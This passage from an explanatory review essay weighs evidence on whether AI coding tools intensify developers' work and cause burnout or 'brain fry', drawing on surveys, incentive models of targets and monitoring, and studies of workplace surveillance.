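The Berkeley article's evidence does not fully support its title. Ranganathan and Ye studied one company of 200 people for eight months, with no comparison group. In that time, the company might have launched a product, lost staff or won a big customer, and any of these would make people busier. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need a similar team without the tools, or measurements from before the tools arrived.

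The article also doesn't include the number of employees who showed each habit. The authors warn of burnout but report no burnout scores. Rogelberg presents this warning as a result, writing that the heavier workload led to more burnout at the company. The authors call their research "in-progress", and no fuller paper appears to have followed by December 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check how they chose their interviewees or how they weighed the accounts of employees who said AI had made life easier.

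On the other hand, watching people work is a good way to catch small habits, such as typing a prompt over lunch, that they are unlikely to remember in a survey months later. The study is therefore decent evidence that work can intensify at a company with no AI mandate, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

Employees can also feel pressure to use AI without a mandate. The fieldwork began in the month that Lütke's memo to Shopify staff became public, so people at other technology companies could read it. An employee whose company had no such rule might still have feared that one was coming, or that colleagues who used AI more would look better when layoffs came. The article doesn't discuss job insecurity, so it doesn't show how much of the extra work came from enthusiasm and how much from worry.

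### The "brain fry" survey

A month after the Berkeley article, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from BCG and the University of California, Riverside published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The survey covered a narrower question, whether using and supervising AI tires people mentally. The researchers coined the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

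*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had ever experienced it. People described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The rate was 26% in marketing and 18% in software engineering, but around 9% among managers and leaders, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Dividing 1,488 people by profession leaves small groups, so the gap between the 18% for software engineers and the 14% average could be due to chance.

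The researchers also compared workers by how much direct AI oversight their jobs required and by how they used AI. The results below come from The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* and from Search Engine Journal.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| High versus low AI oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
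| With versus without brain fry | 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors |
| Active intention to quit, with versus without brain fry | 34% versus 25% |
| AI replaces routine tasks versus other AI use | 15% lower burnout scores, no reduction in mental fatigue |

Most of these percentages are differences in average scores, not shares of workers. If workers with little oversight averaged 3 on a five-point fatigue scale, for example, a score 12% higher would put the others at 3.36. That difference is noticeable but far from collapse. The 14% for mental effort is unrelated to the 14% of AI users who reported brain fry.

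Bedard and her colleagues attribute the strain to how much a person is responsible for. Someone who oversees more AI and has a larger workload must pay attention to more outcomes in the same amount of time. Bedard told Rogelberg that people were getting much more done but had too many decisions to make. One senior engineering manager in the study reported "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

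The survey's results by number of tools fit this explanation. People who used two AI tools rated their productivity considerably higher than people who used one. Ratings were slightly higher still at three tools, but lower among people who used four or more. However, the survey compared different people instead of following the same people as they added tools, and workers may use more tools because their jobs are already fragmented. The number of tools is also a crude measure of how much AI work a person supervises, since a developer can run ten agents from a single program.

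### Why burnout scores fell when mental fatigue did not

People who hand routine tasks to AI have lower burnout scores, which seems to contradict the view that the tools wear workers out. The researchers reply that burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, whereas acute mental fatigue comes from overloading attention and working memory. An engineer who no longer writes tedious test code may resent the job less but still finish the day just as mentally tired from judging an agent's design decisions.

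Gabriella Kellerman, one of the authors, says in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) that employers who look only for signs of burnout "won't see the brain fry". According to UNLEASH, the people in the survey who had brain fry did not have burnout.

Kellerman's distinction between brain fry and burnout is useful, but it doesn't settle whether one leads to the other. She describes burnout as emotional and physical exhaustion, which is only one part of the WHO definition. More importantly, the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether someone with a foggy head in the winter of 2026 had recovered by the spring or become exhausted by the autumn. Kellerman calls brain fry an "early warning indicator", but researchers would have to follow the same workers for months to test whether it predicts burnout.

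The 14% figure has problems too. The question asked about "ever" experiencing brain fry, so a person who had one bad afternoon could answer yes, as could a person who felt it daily. Because the question also names the cause, respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue and whether their use of it was excessive. Nobody asked them the same question about email or meetings, which might have produced a similar rate. Axios reports that the authors answered the objection that 14% is a small share by calling it a "warning sign".

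Workers who do a lot of oversight may also be more senior or have more difficult projects, which would be tiring even without AI. All the answers, including those about errors, are self-reported. The Decoder points out that BCG sells advice on introducing AI, although BCG wouldn't obviously benefit from an unflattering result.

Later work with developers supports the narrower claim that supervising AI is demanding. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest, with 58% rating it very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else were also more likely to say that agents had made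 their work less satisfying, though the correlation was modest (0.34).

Yet 83% of the same developers said agents had reduced their workload, and half of the whole sample reported both a lighter workload and that supervising agents was demanding. These answers are consistent with developers having less to do but concentrating harder each hour, and they conflict with the unqualified claim that AI doesn't reduce work. The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that developers reported both effects, because Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using validated scales, and their volunteers don't represent developers in general.

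*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) asked developers to record tasks as they worked, which relies less on memory. Across 445 tasks, developers reported both higher productivity and higher cognitive load when they used AI. But they used it for 54.6% of their development-heavy tasks and about 8% of the rest. The overall comparison is therefore partly between programming and meetings, and programming may take more concentration.

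### How much happens without an employer's push

Danish research offers a rough way to separate the effect of the tools from that of the employer. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites work by Humlum and Vestergaard in which only about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 17% where employers actively encouraged AI use. Users mostly spent the time they saved on other work rather than leisure, which is consistent with the Berkeley study. However, firms that encourage AI use may differ in other ways, and these figures concern chatbots, which can't take over a long task in the background as an agent can.

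Task expansion looks much more common among software developers with newer tools. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 developers whose answers were analysed, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or impractical, and another 12.4% described new work such as directing agents. The largest group, 45%, described doing familiar work faster. However, the researchers prompted developers to name a new ability and did not ask whether they had dropped anything to make room for it. Microsoft developers also face pressure to use AI, judging by the engineer there who padded token counts out of fear for their job.

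Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, try to separate the strain caused by management pressure from the strain caused by AI adoption itself. They interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. They found costs that included greater mental effort and a heavier workload, even for people who welcomed the tools. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and gave staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use of AI. Alami and colleagues conclude that such pressure amplified the costs but did not create all of them. Some came from the disruption itself, such as having to understand and answer for code one didn't write, and better management could not entirely prevent those.

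In the brain fry survey, workers whose organisations valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores, and brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. This suggests that fatigue depends on the employer as well as the tools, although considerate employers may also give people easier jobs.

Managers can take over the Berkeley cycle when they start to expect the output that workers produce with AI. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, said that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work in less time. Others in the study reported no added stress or said AI had made their work easier. In BCG's larger survey, 60% of respondents said that the bar for "good enough" work had risen. The figure doesn't show who raised it, and developers who feel behind may not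 know whether the pressure comes from a manager, a faster colleague or their own standards.

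## The view that targets and monitoring do the harm

People who blame management for the strain argue that a faster tool gives employees time back unless somebody raises the target. They can accept that some employees fill pauses in their work with prompts without being asked, but they think most of the damage comes when a manager notices the faster pace and makes plans that depend on it.

### One tool, two targets

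Suppose a developer completes 10 tasks in a 40-hour week, at 4 hours each. An AI tool cuts each task to 3.2 hours, so the same 10 tasks take 32 hours. Her manager then raises the target to 12.5 tasks, so she works 40 hours again.

So far she has lost only the free day. But the 3.2 hours per task cover only the work her manager counts. She also spends half an hour per task checking what the AI wrote, so 12.5 tasks take her 46.25 hours.

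| Situation | Tasks per week | Hours per task | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Tool, old target | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Tool, raised target | 12.5 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Tool and checking, old target | 10 | 3.7 | 37 |
| Tool and checking, raised target | 12.5 | 3.7 | 46.25 |

Counting the time she spends checking, she works three hours less a week with the tool under the old target and more than six hours more under the new one. Nothing else differs between the two weeks, so whether she is better off depends only on the target. She could finish at most about 10.8 tasks in 40 hours.

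The assumption that checking goes uncounted is realistic. Feng and colleagues note that checking often uses up the time AI saves on writing code. *At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on developers' well-being, argues that productivity metrics rarely account for the mental load of managing AI-written code, and that companies adopting AI have begun to expect more output while cutting staff. Colleagues can also end up doing the checking. One participant in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a study of developers' productivity with AI, resented spending more time reviewing a colleague's document than the colleague had spent working on it. Another complained of "misplaced expectations and general feelings of dread".

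If the developer works her 46.25 hours without complaint, her manager learns only that 12.5 tasks are possible. Raising the target another 10% next year would bring it to 13.75 tasks and almost 51 hours. When a manager raises a target because a worker met the last one, economists call it the ratchet effect. They developed much of the theory by studying Soviet factories, whose managers avoided beating a quota by much because planners would add the excess to the next one. A developer who expects the same treatment has a good reason to finish her original 10 tasks in 37 hours and say nothing. Her employer then gets less output than it would if it had credibly promised not to change the target.

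### The productivity pressure paradox

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large multinational software company that was heavily promoting AI, and found some who already expected the ratchet. Their paper, *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, was presented at a software engineering conference in 2026. They interviewed one pair of developers from each of 27 teams. Both members of a pair had the same manager, programming language and seniority, but one used GitHub Copilot, the company's approved coding assistant, much more than the other. In April and May 2025, the median frequent user worked with Copilot on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

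Many of these developers felt that managers expected more from them because they had the tools. One frequent user predicted that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools had made anyone more productive. Higher expectations often meant tighter deadlines, which left little time to learn to use the tools well. Developers who tried the assistant under a deadline and got a poor result went back to the methods they knew. One described a "chicken or egg problem", because getting better at writing prompts would take productive time.

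Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox". Pressure for quick gains takes away the practice time that would produce them. In the example above, a developer who hasn't yet learned to use the tool still needs 4 hours per task, so the raised target takes her 50 hours and leaves her less time to practice than colleagues who already know the tool.

Support for learning varied a lot within the company. One part of it set aside three to five days a semester for learning. Elsewhere, a developer had more than 10 meetings about learning AI on the calendar in some weeks and did not want to attend any of them. Developers preferred demonstrations by a teammate on the team's own code. In the terms of the Job Demands-Resources model, training works as a resource only if it fits the job and someone sets aside time for it.

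The paired design also slightly weakens the case against managers, because the same pressure can leave one person behind and not another. Both members of each pair worked for the same manager, but one had taken up the tool and the other mostly hadn't. One developer set aside a whole day to experiment, while a teammate stuck to uses that others had already tested.

The study has other limits. Miller and colleagues interviewed volunteers at one company and don't report how many described the paradox. They say that their method can't establish causes, and they didn't measure working hours or burnout. Their interviews are good evidence that developers felt that expectations were rising and lacked time to learn, but they don't show that anyone became ill as a result.

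### Why better measurement draws out more effort

In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of how an employer gets more effort by measuring work better. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

In the model, a worker's measured output is *pe* plus noise, where *e* is her effort and *p* is how much a unit of effort produces. The noise is luck, such as an easy assignment or a broken test server, and its variance is *s*. Effort costs her the equivalent of *ce*²/2 in money, so each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last, and *r* is how much she dislikes risk. The employer pays her a fixed sum *a* plus a share *b* of her measured output. Holmström and Milgrom showed that this form of pay is the best available under their assumptions.

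The worker values this contract at

*a* + *bpe* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*s*/2.

The last term is the value she places on the risk in her pay. One more unit of effort earns her *bp* and costs her *ce*, so she increases her effort until the two are equal, at *e* = *bp*/*c*.

The employer now has to choose *b*. A larger share motivates her but exposes her to more luck, and she will want compensation for that. Because the fixed sum can split the gains in any proportion, the employer does best by making the total as large as possible. That total is *pe* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*s*/2. Substituting the worker's effort into it and setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

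*b* = *p*² / (*p*² + *rcs*).

The table keeps *r* and *c* at 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of the changes and their rough size matter.

| What AI changes | *p* | *s* | Bonus share *b* | Effort *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Work is more productive | 1.2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Measurement is less noisy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

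Higher productivity raises effort even without an employer. A freelancer who keeps all her output has a share of 1, so her effort, *p*/*c*, rises from 1 to 1.2. Jiang and colleagues make the same point, which supports the view that the tools intensify work by themselves. They add that the effect reverses if AI replaces what the worker does instead of making her effort more valuable.

The case against management rests on the row for less noisy measurement. Noise enters the formula for effort only through *b*, so closer monitoring raises effort only because the employer ties more pay to a measure it now trusts more.

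In the last row, the worker puts in 78% more effort than at the start and is no better off. The employer only has to match her best alternative, and it can adjust her fixed pay until the contract is worth exactly that much to her. Her expected bonus rises by 0.54, from 0.25 to 0.79, while her fixed pay falls by 0.26. She takes home 0.28 more, which just covers the extra effort and risk. The rest of the gain goes to the employer. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a competitive market, it may then go to customers through lower prices. A worker with more bargaining power could keep some of it as pay or free time.

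She is no worse off either. In this model, harder work never harms anyone, because a worker who got a bad deal would leave. Anyone who argues that targets damage people has to explain why real jobs don't work like this.

### What happens to work that nobody counts

In a 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom analyzed incentives for workers who, like programmers, have more than one task. Suppose a developer divides her limited energy between writing features, which the company counts, and reviewing code and mentoring juniors, which it can't measure well. Moving an hour from review to features takes no extra effort and earns her a bonus, so rewarding features pulls her away from review even if nobody tells her to neglect it.

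Suppose an hour of feature work is worth $100 to the company and an hour of review is worth $150, because review catches faults and teaches people. On a plain salary, an engineer spends 28 hours on features and 12 on review. A bonus for features leads her to move 8 hours from review to features. The company gains $800 of visible feature work but loses $1,200 of review it can't see, so it is $400 worse off before paying the bonus.

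Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, the best bonus on the measurable part can be small or zero. This helps explain why companies pay so many professionals a salary. It also means that measuring one task better can make things worse if the rest of the work stays as hard to measure.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the same problem. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in 1997, when she wrote about audits of British universities: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of merged pull requests gives some indication of how much a team gets done, as long as no one has a stake in it. Once pay depends on that number, people may neglect work it doesn't count, or inflate the number itself, as the engineers who burned tokens for the leaderboards did.

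*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The 1991 paper would lead one to expect this decline in reviewing, which the target didn't count. But AI also produced far more code to review, which could have overwhelmed the reviewers without any target, so the figures can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the volume.

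### Why the model fits salaried developers poorly

Few developers earn a share of their output. They get a salary, a rating that raises or lowers their bonus in steps, and some risk of dismissal. Someone just below a cut-off has a strong reason to work harder, while someone in the middle of a band has almost none. If the company expects a fixed share of staff in each band, as Meta does, each person's target also depends on colleagues' output. The smooth relation between *b* and *e* doesn't describe these incentives, although the general idea that stronger incentives bring more effort still holds.

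Fixed pay doesn't adjust as easily in practice either. Employers rarely cut a developer's salary, so they may instead gain by asking for more work at the same pay. The developer who works 46.25 hours for a 40-hour salary has lost about 14% of her hourly pay. In the model, she would move to another employer, but that is difficult when technology companies are laying people off, and harder if the other employers have raised their targets too.

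The standard version also ignores how wealth affects people's choices. It assumes constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that someone's dislike of a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how much money they have. In this model, better pay doesn't make a worker want more free time. Jiang and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings and describe an extension in which better-off workers choose more leisure. Many developers earn enough for that to matter, and some would probably trade part of a raise for time off.

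Most importantly for burnout, *c* never changes in the model. A worker who puts in 0.89 this year can do the same next year and find it no harder. In reality, someone who recovers too little finds each further hour harder. If exhaustion raised *c* from 1 to 1.5, her effort under the best contract would fall from 0.89 to 0.53, close to its level before AI. An employer that looks only at the first quarter after raising a target could easily miss this decline.

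### What monitoring does to stress and performance

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring much more than AI targets. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, found that monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). Monitoring had essentially no relation to performance (−0.01).

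A correlation of 0.11 is small, and means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The correlation was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratories, where volunteers have no job to lose. Monitoring was also correlated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources (0.09), although employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behaviour.

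Siegel and colleagues also looked at monitoring combined with performance targets, which is closer to what technology companies do. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without, but the margins of error overlap widely. The correlation with stress did not clearly differ. Feedback from the monitoring system mattered more. The correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave feedback and about zero when it didn't. A developer whose screen constantly shows her AI spending gets this kind of feedback.

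Performance did not improve even where monitoring came with targets. This fits poorly with the 1987 model, although a target is not the same as a share of output. One explanation is that keystrokes and hours online are poor measures of useful work, so collecting them doesn't reduce the noise in measuring it. Another is that people get used to being watched. Cornelius König, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, says in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* that workers may briefly improve and then return to their normal routines.

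An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions. Liu and colleagues propose that monitoring makes people feel treated as objects, and that some respond with hostility and worse work, while others tackle the problem and perform better. They support this with online experiments, a field survey of 224 people and a study that followed 96 people over 10 days. If they are right, a company could see steady output while relations among its staff got worse.

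Explaining the monitoring seems to make a difference. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, varied whether workers were under surveillance and whether they heard a reason based on their performance. Surveillance had no significant average effect on output. Workers who got no explanation produced less, even when the unexplained change was the removal of surveillance. Scientific American reports on a meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, in which workers who understood how employers monitored them and would use the data felt more fairly treated and were more satisfied.

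The largest recent study on health is *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026). It uses a 2022 survey of 27,242 European workers, who were asked whether their employers used digital devices to monitor them, allocate their tasks, or have third parties rate their performance. Each additional practice was associated with 6–11% higher odds of health problems such as fatigue, headaches, or stress, depression or anxiety. Only monitoring was associated with all five problems studied.

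About 28% of the workers reported stress, depression or anxiety. Starting from that average, the 11% higher odds associated with monitoring would raise the share to about 30%. Each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure, bullying or a lack of autonomy, was associated with 85% higher odds, which would raise the share to about 42%. These figures suggest that bad working conditions do much more harm than digital monitoring.

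However, the comparison may understate the effect of monitoring. Müller and colleagues held the ordinary stressors constant, so if managers use monitoring to speed people up, the resulting strain is attributed to time pressure instead. They surveyed workers only once, so the results could also partly reflect stressed workers being quicker to notice that they are being monitored.

Almost none of this evidence concerns developers using AI. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined date from 2009 or earlier, and the European survey predates ChatGPT. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026), a review of 41 sources, warns that findings from routine work may not transfer to professionals, for whom the effects on performance are mixed. Monitoring probably adds a little stress on average, but it is less clear what happens when a well-paid engineer could lose a bonus because of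 the monitored number. Jiang and colleagues' time diaries only partly address that question.

### The employers' reply

Employers can answer that judging people without numbers is also unfair. A manager who relies on memory and impressions may favour friends, people who talk a lot in meetings, or whoever sits nearby. A quiet developer who does a lot of good work could use a record of it to challenge a poor rating. This is a serious argument, but the monitoring studies do little to test it. Siegel and colleagues list fair evaluation among the benefits that supporters claim, but do not measure whether monitoring reduces favouritism. Favouritism can also affect the numbers, because a manager can raise a friend's count by giving that friend the easy tasks.

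The evidence that measurement can improve results is better. Ko and Baek (2025), in *The effect of computer monitoring on employees' productivity in telecommuting arrangements*, found that after a company began monitoring remote staff, low performers' productivity rose more than other employees' did. Colleagues who had been covering for them might welcome that. But departures also rose, and losing experienced people may cancel an employer's productivity gains.

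Monitoring can even benefit the people being monitored. *Cleaning House* examined 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, productivity rose, and workers earned more in tips. But theft is plainly wrong and fairly easy to define, whereas a low count of pull requests might mean that a developer is idle or that she spent the month on one hard problem.

Employers can also defend the higher targets. They pay for the tools, their competitors have the same ones, and a developer who finishes 12.5 tasks at 3.2 hours each is working the same 40 hours as before. If each task really took 3.2 hours, she would have little to complain about except that she got none of the gain. The problem in the example is that the target leaves out the time spent checking. A manager who included that time would set the target at 10.8 tasks, and the company would still get 8% more work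 in an ordinary week.

This narrows the disagreement to which measures a company uses and whether its managers know what the work involves. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which a retailer removed a checklist from some of its stores. Stores benefited only where regional managers had predicted they would. Staff trust and commitment rose alongside the benefits, which apparently did not come from the time saved. The company then dropped a checklist that staff found demeaning from all its stores and kept another that helped them coordinate their work.

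## The view that AI lightens work and the strain will pass

Optimists think AI takes over the dullest parts of a developer's job, lets one person do work that used to need several, and makes the job more enjoyable. They can accept that developers are tired, but they attribute the tiredness to learning new tools in companies that still run the old way, and they expect it to fade as people and companies adapt.

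### What developers gain

AI has relieved most developers of some routine work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional engineers how AI had changed the time they spent on six tasks. By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Engineers described handing over boilerplate (the standard code that many programs need), small functions and puzzling error messages. Vella and Blincoe also review earlier research, which found that developers most want to delegate tests and documentation, the tasks they enjoy least, and to keep building new features themselves. A developer free to divide the work this way should have a better job, which fits the lower burnout scores of people who hand routine tasks to AI.

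Developers can like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,898 engineers with access to GitHub Copilot were satisfied with it, although around 60% saved less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 saved at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. These results are good news about morale, but saving half an hour a week barely lightens a workload.

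But people who hand routine work to AI also lose the rest it gave them. In a 2026 survey by Lenny's Newsletter, one technology worker said they used to recover during repetitive tasks, and that eight hours a day of purely creative or strategic work was "not realistic".

### Why the strain could be temporary

Learning a tool adds work before the tool saves any. In a LinkedIn survey, more than half of professionals said AI training felt like a second job (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Over half of professionals think AI trainings feel like a second job*).

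Suppose a developer has 40 hours of work a week. In her first months with an AI tool, it saves her 2 hours a week but she spends 5 learning it, so she works 43. A year later it saves her 8 hours and she spends 1 keeping up with new features, so she works 33. A researcher who surveyed her only in the first months would conclude that AI had made her job harder. But if her employer raised her target, the extra work could still fill the 7 hours she gained.

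Economists have seen similar delays with earlier technologies. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work.

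Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called this pattern the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology spends time on training and redesigning its work, and the statistics count that time as a cost but don't count the new skills and routines as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first, then rises when the company starts to benefit from those skills and routines. In its guide to returns on AI, DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, similarly warns managers of an initial "productivity dip" after a rollout.

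Some companies have begun to reorganise. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said working with agents had made employees' jobs more solitary and that the company had stepped in. Companies can fix problems like this once they notice them, which gives some reason to hope that the strain will pass.

However, the history of electricity and computers is about output, which can rise without work getting easier. Ford reorganised its car production around a moving assembly line in 1913. Workers hated the pace, and the company had to hire several times its workforce that year to replace those who left. In early 1914 it roughly doubled pay, to $5 a day, to get workers to put up with the strain. The system was a great success for Ford, but the strain did not simply pass as workers got used to it.

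### What technology workers reported in 2026

A survey by Lenny's Newsletter, a publication about building products and careers in technology, contains evidence for and against the optimistic view. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) presented the results in July. The survey drew 5,920 responses, and the analysis covers the 5,332 people who were working at the time.

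These people were not typical developers, as 46.9% were product managers and only 12.6% (roughly 670) were engineers. About 46% were managers or more senior, and 5.5% were early in their careers. They volunteered from the audience of a newsletter that bundles AI products with its subscriptions, so they may be keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

Segal and Rachitsky asked how working with AI had changed the way people saw themselves as professionals.

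| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified: can do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined: role is changing, not clearly for better or worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilized: less sure of their place or what is really theirs | 13.9% |
| Diminished: feel less essential or valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

About half of respondents felt amplified by AI, but only 18.9% felt destabilized or diminished. Most of the other half gave a neutral answer, so describing that half of the workforce as shaken by AI overstates the result.

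Other answers also support the optimistic view. Of the respondents, 82% said AI made them at least moderately better at their jobs, and 42.6% said they enjoyed their work very much or extremely, compared with 20.6% who enjoyed it slightly or not at all. When Segal and Rachitsky grouped people by their emotions about AI, the largest group, 41%, was mostly excited and curious. Another 12% were resentful, and all of them felt pressured to use AI.

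Yet the share who called themselves moderately, very or completely burned out rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026, while the share who were optimistic about their careers fell from 54.8% to 48.7%. The burnout figure depends heavily on the cut-off, since only 26.2% called themselves very or completely burned out. It also comes from a single self-rating, not a validated scale.

The 2025 survey had more than 8,200 respondents (Lenny's Newsletter, 2025). With samples this large, chance would normally move the 11-point difference by less than two points. A change in who answered could move it much more, because Segal and Rachitsky did not track the same people between years. The newsletter may have gained more tired readers, or tired readers may have been more eager to respond.

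If the rise is real, it counts against the view that strain fades with practice, because people in 2026 had a year's more experience with AI. The respondents' worries suggest a reason. Only 22% feared losing their job to AI, but 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay and 46% about getting stuck at an unsustainable pace. People who felt amplified by AI were less burned out than those who felt diminished by it, but this doesn't show that AI protected them, because people who are already exhausted may find the tools harder to learn and may view them more negatively. The quality of a person's manager predicted burnout better than their feelings about AI did.

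### DORA's estimate for AI use and burnout

Google's *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) found no measurable relationship between AI adoption and burnout. It drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material.

DORA's burnout measure is better than a single question because its four items together cover all three parts of the WHO definition. *Survey Questions* lists the items, which concern the previous three months: feeling burned out, feeling indifferent or cynical about work, feeling ineffective, and letting feelings about work harm life outside it. The researchers scored AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it to solve problems, and how much they trusted its output. They estimated how burnout would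 differ between two people with the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of adoption.

Comparing heavy and light users of AI can miss the harm that worries critics of management. If a company shortens everyone's deadlines because of AI, both groups suffer and the comparison shows no difference. The adoption score also includes trust, so it partly measures how much people like AI. A developer who distrusts AI's output but uses it all day because her manager insists scores lower than an enthusiast who uses it just as much.

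The best evidence for adaptation is the change between DORA's 2024 and 2025 surveys. In 2024, people with higher AI adoption tended to spend less of their time on work they considered valuable than people with lower adoption, but in 2025 they tended to spend more. The link between AI adoption and the speed of software delivery also turned from negative to positive. Google's researchers suggest that people had learned what to hand over to AI, that organisations had adjusted, and that the tools had improved. Higher adoption was also associated with more pride in one's achievements.

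Burnout did not improve along with the other outcomes, and it showed no link with AI adoption in either year. Google attributes this to causes that a coding tool can't change, such as leadership, unstable priorities and workplace culture. Its interviews also suggested that some organisations had responded to faster work by expecting more of it, which leaves the balance of demands and resources unchanged. Google sells AI tools, but this explanation does little to promote them.

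The estimate is also old by the standards of AI. In the summer of 2025, 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode. DORA's list of reports includes no later annual survey. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), which DORA published in June, argues that fear of low token counts creates stress and burnout, but it gives no new estimate.

### Studies that follow developers over time

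A controlled trial could show whether AI makes work more pleasant as well as faster, but few researchers have tested both. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that studies explicitly about productivity mostly measure output and time, with less attention to well-being.

Vella and Blincoe describe two short trials that did ask developers about their experience. A three-week randomised trial compared developers' beliefs before and after they got an AI assistant, and a six-week trial at a large bank surveyed participants repeatedly. Neither lasted long enough to show the end of a learning period, and the researchers behind the three-week trial recommended following people for six months to a year. Other studies in Vella and Blincoe's review found more enjoyment with AI but less autonomy and lingering doubt about whether the code is correct. In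 one, AI-generated code raised markers of stress among novices.

In their own study, they asked 95 engineers in October 2024, and again in April 2025, how AI affected their productivity, mental effort, concentration and the speed of feedback on their work. The engineers rated the effect on productivity as positive both times. Their ratings for concentration and mental effort got worse but stayed above neutral. On the optimists' account, six more months of practice should have improved those ratings.

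Vella and Blincoe also compared how much time engineers felt they spent on checking tasks, such as review and testing, with how much they felt they spent on creating software. Checking scored higher, and the gap widened from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Practice may make engineers quicker at checking, but their jobs will still include more of it.

The study had no comparison group, and 41% of the original participants lived in New Zealand. It also left out engineers who had stopped using AI by the second survey, who might have had the worst experiences. Optimists can also point out that most of the engineers didn't spend the six months practicing with the same set of tools, since the average number of AI tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9 and 82% changed their combination. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the case that the strain will pass, because if people have to learn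 new tools every few months, learning becomes a permanent part of the workload.

If people get better at using AI with practice, the time they save should keep growing. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that developers save more time with AI every quarter. Yet in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, reports growing frustration with the tools in the same research.

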